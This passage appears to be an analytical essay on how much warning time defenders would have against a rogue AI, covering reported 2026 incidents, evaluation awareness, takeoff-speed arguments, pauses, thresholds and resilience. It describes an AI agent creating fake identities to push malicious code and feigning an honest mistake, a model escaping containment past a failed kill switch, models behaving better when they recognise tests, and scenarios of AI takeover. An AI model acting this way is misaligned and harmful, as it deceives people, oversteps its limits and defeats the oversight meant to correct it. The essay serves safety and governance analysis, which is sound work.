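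The response to the July attack was much stronger. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It locked away the experimental model, delayed some training of its most advanced models, tightened limits on internet access and put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning. Outsiders learned about the earlier signs largely because OpenAI chose to tell them. Platformer points out that no law required it to publish so much detail. A developer could therefore learn from its own warning without its competitors hearing about it.

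### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Less than a week after OpenAI went public about its incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had one too. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The numbers are small, and AISI cautions that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so none of them had to escape containment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)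 adds that AISI's cyber tests no longer give models internet access by default.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project that had nothing to do with the test. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When people objected, it pretended to have fixed an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. It stopped only when it reached its limit on text output, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This is closer to rogue behaviour than most of what happened at Hugging Face, because the agent was trying to defeat an attempt to stop it.

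AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, far quicker than OpenAI's response, and found no resulting harm. But the unauthorised activity had begun three days before the discovery. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert, because AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. The malicious code failed because a person refused to approve it. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

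As at OpenAI, some of the tasks were broken, and mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't succeed without breaking the rules. Impossible tasks probably make this behaviour more common, but they can't fully explain it, because some agents did the same thing when their instructions were sound.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation to test whether the incident can be dismissed because the agent thought everything was simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence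 of misalignment even when a model says it believes it is in a simulation.

AISI (2026) draws a practical conclusion, that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Why later models behave better

AISI and Anthropic each compared Mythos 5 with newer models and found that the newer ones misbehaved far less. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised they were being tested, as XenoSpectrum explains.

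These explanations have opposite implications for warning time. If training has made the models safer, fewer incidents mean less danger. If the models have become better at recognising tests, they could behave just as badly as before outside tests, and developers would have lost a source of warnings. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of realistic situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will attack in only 2% of them overall, the same rate as a model that really has become ten times safer.

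Models seem to be recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a significant choice. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32% to 36%.

Even if this awareness had prevented every attack in those 43% of cases, it would lower a true rate of 20% only to about 11%. Awareness alone couldn't make a dangerous model look ten times safer, unless models recognise hacking tests much more often than they recognise Anthropic's audits. But nobody outside Anthropic can make this correction with real figures. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or whether the change is for better or worse.

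## How defenders can gain time or strength

Defenders can use AI too, so the defeat threshold, U, rises with the capability of the best AI they can trust. The simple model treats U as fixed, which would be right if defenders' tools never improved. A rogue AI with a capability of 80 might be unbeatable for people working alone but lose to people using a trusted AI at 78.

### What a lead is worth

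When both sides use AI, the outcome depends on how far ahead the rogue AI is. Suppose it wins only if it is at least 6 points above the defenders' best AI, which is always three months behind. If AI improves by 15 points a year, the rogue AI leads by 3.75 points, which is too little to win. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the same three-month gap gives it a lead of 7.5 points, and it wins.

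| Speed of progress | Value of a three-month lead | Lead that is enough to win |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 3.75 points | 4.8 months |
| 30 points a year | 7.5 points | 2.4 months |
| 90 points a year | 22.5 points | 24 days |

If Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, as METR found, a competitor that has sped up just as much and is still three months behind now has a capability gap about twice as large to close.

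Large steps in capability make the balance between defenders and a rogue AI less stable. Suppose a system 30 points better arrives every two years, and defenders get each one three months after it could have gone rogue. The two sides are level for 21 months out of every 24, and the rogue AI is 30 points ahead for the other three. With smooth progress at the same average speed, the rogue AI would never be more than 3.75 points ahead.

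Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. He thought the worst case was a sudden discovery, because its owner could use it to find all the other improvements first.

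### Whether a gradual takeoff can have one winner

Many people who expect gradual progress also expect competitors to keep one another in check. Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued as follows:

1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.
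2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and about 4 months should be worth as much as those 30 years.
3. Technology projects quite often have leads that long.
4. An AI company could keep its lead by hiding its discoveries while using everything that others publish.

Kokotajlo answered the usual objection, that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, by arguing that a project doesn't have to, because it has its own secrets as well as everyone's public results. He also doubted that spying would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He estimated at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world, even if takeoff was gradual.

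He later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage"), he said he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 300 secret ideas and its competitors find 100 a year, so it is three years ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, competitors find 1,000 ideas a year and could match those 300 in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 3,000 secret ideas.

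Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This happens if both companies keep all their discoveries secret, as the table above assumes. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

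This makes a decisive lead less likely when progress is widely shared, but doesn't rule one out. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive lead. Christiano agreed that a major country might one day win a war easily because of its technology, but he didn't expect this of a company. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company, probably one that its own AI systems had already taken over, gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

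Commenters on the review objected that power might depend on how many secret ideas a company has, rather than how many months ahead it is, and he didn't fully resolve this problem. If they are right, the company with 300 secrets neither gains nor loses power when everybody speeds up.

### Buterin's case for defence

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has an ending in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin argued in July 2025 that this ending underrates defence. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reprints his essay with replies from Kokotajlo and others.

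Buterin's main objection to the scenario is that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet even in the ending he criticises, people have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest can surely install air filters and sensors in buildings.

In the scenario, the AI kills people with engineered diseases. Buterin estimated that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people as soon as they were infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise have infected 15 people, they would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. But Buterin's overall estimate was a 10- to 20-fold reduction, and at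 the low end each patient would still infect an average of 1.5 others.

He also expected computer security to favour defenders in the long run, because developers could use AI to find a program's flaws before releasing it. People would have their own AI, running on their own machines, to check what they were told and help them resist AI persuasion. He accepted that a full biological war would be extremely dangerous even with these defences. But imperfect defences can still help, since an AI already in a strong position might not attack if the attack would probably go at least partly wrong.

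Kokotajlo replied that defenders six months behind would probably lose. He said he'd be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader during an intelligence explosion. At least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, but he expected the extra work of making AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months. In the earlier example, with AI improving by 30 points a year, four months of extra work would put the defenders' AI 10 points behind, well over the 6-point gap that decides the outcome.

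Davidson thought a six-month delay would be fine, because both defenders and an AI trying to take over would need years to build physical infrastructure. The disagreement seems to depend on what the AI has to do to win. Defenders who are six months behind can still build their own robot army if the AI needs two years to build one, but six months is far too long if the AI can win within weeks by hacking and persuasion.

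One concern in several replies was that the defenders' AI might not be on their side. If every leading AI is misaligned, the AI systems may join forces against people, or build poor versions of the defences that matter. Davidson hoped that people could make one of these systems a better offer and get it to expose the others. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots encourage before those delusions became a problem, and asked why anyone should expect defences against worse things to come first.

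Buterin is right that a fixed U is too pessimistic. But his argument holds only if defenders stay close to the leader, and he concluded that letting one developer get far ahead is itself dangerous. He also said his case gets stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agreed.

### Progress that outsiders can't see

Defenders outside an AI company mostly have to rely on models that the company has released. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). While such a model stays inside the company, defenders elsewhere have to use weaker ones.

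Secrecy can turn smooth progress into jumps for outsiders. Suppose a company improves its best model by 1.25 points a month. If it releases a new model every month, outsiders see small steps. If it releases one every six months, they see steps of 7.5 points. If it releases nothing for a year, they see one 15-point jump, as large as the gap between the danger threshold (D) and U. If progress is twice as fast, a year without releases leads to a 30-point jump.

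Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that the leading AI companies would "go quiet" early in a takeoff and keep their discoveries to themselves. Outside defenders would then lose both the warning and the tools. But releasing every model immediately would give criminals access at the same time as hospitals and power companies. A developer can partly avoid both problems by giving defenders early access.

### A shutdown that came too late

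A slow response can fail even when the warning is clear. In a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027*, well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials played out a crisis in which an AI obviously went rogue. They agreed to shut AI down worldwide and unplugged the servers, but securing everything took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Participants largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find a way to expand.

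One game isn't enough to estimate how often a shutdown would fail. The organisers decided how capable the AI was and how quickly it could hide, and the players could have won easily under different assumptions. Still, the game illustrates that agreeing on a shutdown can be useless if carrying it out takes too long.

The players had also switched off every AI that might have helped them find the rogue one. If U depends on the best AI available to defenders, a total shutdown lowers U while also taking machines away from the rogue AI. The shutdown works best if it's quick enough that nothing escapes.

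### Comparing ways to gain time

Defenders can slow progress, shorten their own delays or raise U. The figures below start from a 15-point gap, smooth progress and 3 months of delays. A negative figure means defenders are ready only after the AI has become unbeatable.

| Change | Usable time at 30 points a year | Usable time at 90 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | −1 month |
| Raise U by 5 points | 5 months | −0.3 months |
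| Halve the delays | 4.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Limit progress to 15 points a year | 9 months | 9 months |

At the slower speed, raising U by 5 points helps slightly more than halving the delays. At the faster speed, only halving the delays or limiting progress leaves any usable time. Smaller steps aren't in the table because they make a window more likely but don't lengthen the average one.

### Smaller steps between tests

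When a developer can't build a series of slightly better models, it can still test one model several times during training. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required a test each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

Suppose the next model will use 64 times as much effective compute as the last and be 30 points more capable. Testing it at every fourfold increase means testing at 4, 16 and 64 times the last model's compute. If each fourfold increase adds the same amount of capability, the tests are 10 points apart, so at least one must fall inside the 15-point gap. A single test at the end would have a one in two chance of falling inside it.

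Anthropic has since moved towards a schedule based on dates. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE. A company can test its models more often than it reports on them, but a date-based schedule gets weaker as progress speeds up. At 15 points a year, models gain 7.5 points in six months. At 90 points a year, they gain 45 in six months and 22.5 in three, which is still more than the whole gap. An interval based on effective compute keeps the tests closer together in capability, however fast progress is.

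The main objection to frequent testing is that tests may miss what a model can do. The training that makes a model good at long tasks comes late, so a dangerous skill might appear only near the end. Models also recognise many tests, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Frequent testing reduces the size of the capability jump developers face, but it doesn't slow progress, and it speeds up the response only if somebody is ready to act on a bad result.

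### Early-warning thresholds

A developer can decide in advance what it will treat as a warning, so it doesn't lose time arguing about whether there's a problem. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI speeding up its research, based on whether progress has become twice as fast. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold.

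METR published this on 5 November, 113 days after the date in question. At 30 points a year, AI gains about 9 points in 113 days, which is well over half of the gap between D and U. METR began its work in August and had seen private evidence before it published, so Anthropic was uninformed for at most part of that time, while the public was uninformed for all of it.

A threshold at exactly 2 is hard to use when the true speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3. An estimate of 1.97 falls short of the threshold by only 0.03, which is far smaller than the error, so that gap shouldn't decide whether the estimate counts as a warning. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than Anthropic's public wording, which put the figure below 2.

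Choosing what to measure is also difficult. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. A warning tied to full automation could come after much of the acceleration had happened.

Developers may also change a threshold once they cross it. Mowshowitz predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crosses a company's line but seems harmless, the company will move the line or otherwise ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line. He would still prefer them to honour thresholds even when they seem not to matter. I think he is right about the incentive to move the line, and it is the main weakness of any threshold that a company sets and judges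 for itself.

### Auditors and a speed limit

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Alan Chan and colleagues called for outside supervision of the leading AI companies. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They want governments to place auditors inside these companies, which would also have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their AI is improving, how they divide their research spending and whether they let AI make high-stakes research decisions.

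Embedded auditors would mainly help detect problems sooner. If a company uses a dangerous model internally for 4 months before releasing it, an auditor could raise the alarm in the first week. But an auditor needs permission to tell someone, and Anthropic kept METR from publishing most of its most informative evidence. An auditor with a legal duty to inform the government could warn it without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

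Chan and colleagues also propose a speed limit on capability growth, along with safety requirements that companies must meet before continuing. They suggest monitoring high-stakes experiments and building the means to shut them down. In the simple model, a limit of 15 points a year keeps the window at 12 months, even if automated research could produce gains of 90 points a year.

A limit on average speed wouldn't guarantee a window, because it would still allow a large jump after a long pause. The rule would also have to limit the size of each step, for example by requiring a test after every 5 points of progress.

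The biggest practical obstacle to a speed limit is that there is no agreed scale for setting one. Even if there were, a company could focus its work on whatever the scale left out. Chan and colleagues stress that an intelligence explosion is far from certain, but they warn that once one begins, "the window for action may close" (Olson 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). If governments started negotiating a speed limit only then, it would probably come too late.

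### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026. In August it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety policy.

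OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model had found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses the model could look up. OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

The eleven-day pause directly gained hardly any time, since at 30 points a year, AI progresses by less than one point in eleven days. The pause's value depends on what OpenAI fixed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

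A faster off switch removes most of the delay between deciding to stop a model and stopping it, but it doesn't shorten the time before that decision. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the first signs in late May to recognise the problem, then about a day to begin containing it, so a faster switch would have saved a day at most. The switch also can't stop a copy that is already running on somebody else's computers.

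OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes that developers justify continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run in structured safety documents before they proceed. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power rely on. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases are harder to make for AI, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour nobody has seen before.

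### When a delay lowers the risk

A pause can also make things worse if a dangerous AI is already in use. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this as a trade-off between longer exposure and the safety knowledge researchers gain in the meantime.

With Gan's figures, a month of safety research cuts all later risk by about 8%. If keeping AI at its present level carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, a one-month pause adds about 1 percentage point of risk. The research done during the pause removes about 3.3 points if the later risk is 40%, but only 0.4 points if it is 5%. The pause breaks even when the later risk is roughly 12%. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, it only adds risk.

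That favours pausing just below D, when waiting is still fairly safe, although other people are hardest to convince at that point.

A pause by one laboratory is less effective when it has competitors. In Gan's model, three competing laboratories get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing power each may use for capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one laboratory holds back, its competitors slow down only partly, and most of the benefit disappears. These figures depend on assumptions that Gan took largely from a scenario, so the percentages are less useful than the comparison between one laboratory holding back and all of them doing so.

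In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with competitors. Siddiqui notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that the companies may struggle to agree. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and in the model it doesn't slow the race.

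OpenAI has since proposed shared capability limits. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before going beyond each one. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company hasn't said where the first limit should be or how a developer would show this.

### Pauses between countries

A pause that binds companies in only one country does not stop their foreign competitors. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tests whether such a pause could last.

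A pause in AI research becomes harder to enforce over time because computing power keeps growing. If a country that is 6 months behind breaks the agreement at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the paused leader's level. If it waits two years, it needs less than 6 months, because it has far more chips. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and respond, and the more both sides need to spend on monitoring.

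In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. That extends to about 26 months if both countries keep doing verified safety research, and to about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Neither change alone extends it to nearly five years. Limiting the growth of computing power as well would address the cause directly, but countries would give up chips that they could use for other things.

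### Resilience and recovery

Some measures help even if nobody slows down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Resilience measures are meant to move incidents out of the impossible category, which amounts to raising U.

Gruetzemacher's approach relies on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent AI can't get around. For example, people could keep hand-operated switches for power supplies and build robots that obey only cryptographically signed commands. An AI operating worldwide needs data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots, so defenders who can reliably cut off any of these have a way to contain it.

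Greater resilience also helps against large jumps. If it raises U from 75 to 80, the gap grows from 15 points to 20, and with 30-point steps the chance of a response window rises from 50% to 67%. A speed limit alone would not change that chance.

Preparation can also shorten the response. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, for accidents such as many AI systems competing for electricity faster than people can follow. If an AI is resisting, defenders would first isolate individual systems, then shut down networks and, in the worst case, power grids.

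Turning off a power grid to stop a rogue AI could halt food deliveries and kill people who depend on medical equipment. Leaders who expect this may hesitate until it's too late. Stocks of food and medicine, backup power and a plan for keeping the government running would reduce the harm and make a quick decision easier. These preparations might also discourage an AI from going rogue, because it would be less sure of winning.

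The main objection is that a rogue AI may not attack where the defences are strongest. Physical switches don't help if the AI persuades the people in charge not to use them, and protecting a whole country's infrastructure takes years. Gruetzemacher's framework also leaves out detection, though OpenAI lost most of its time at that stage in the Hugging Face case.

Recovery is also risky. If defenders reconnect their networks before removing every copy of the AI, it can restart from a dormant copy on someone's device, and defenders may have fewer supplies left for a second shutdown.
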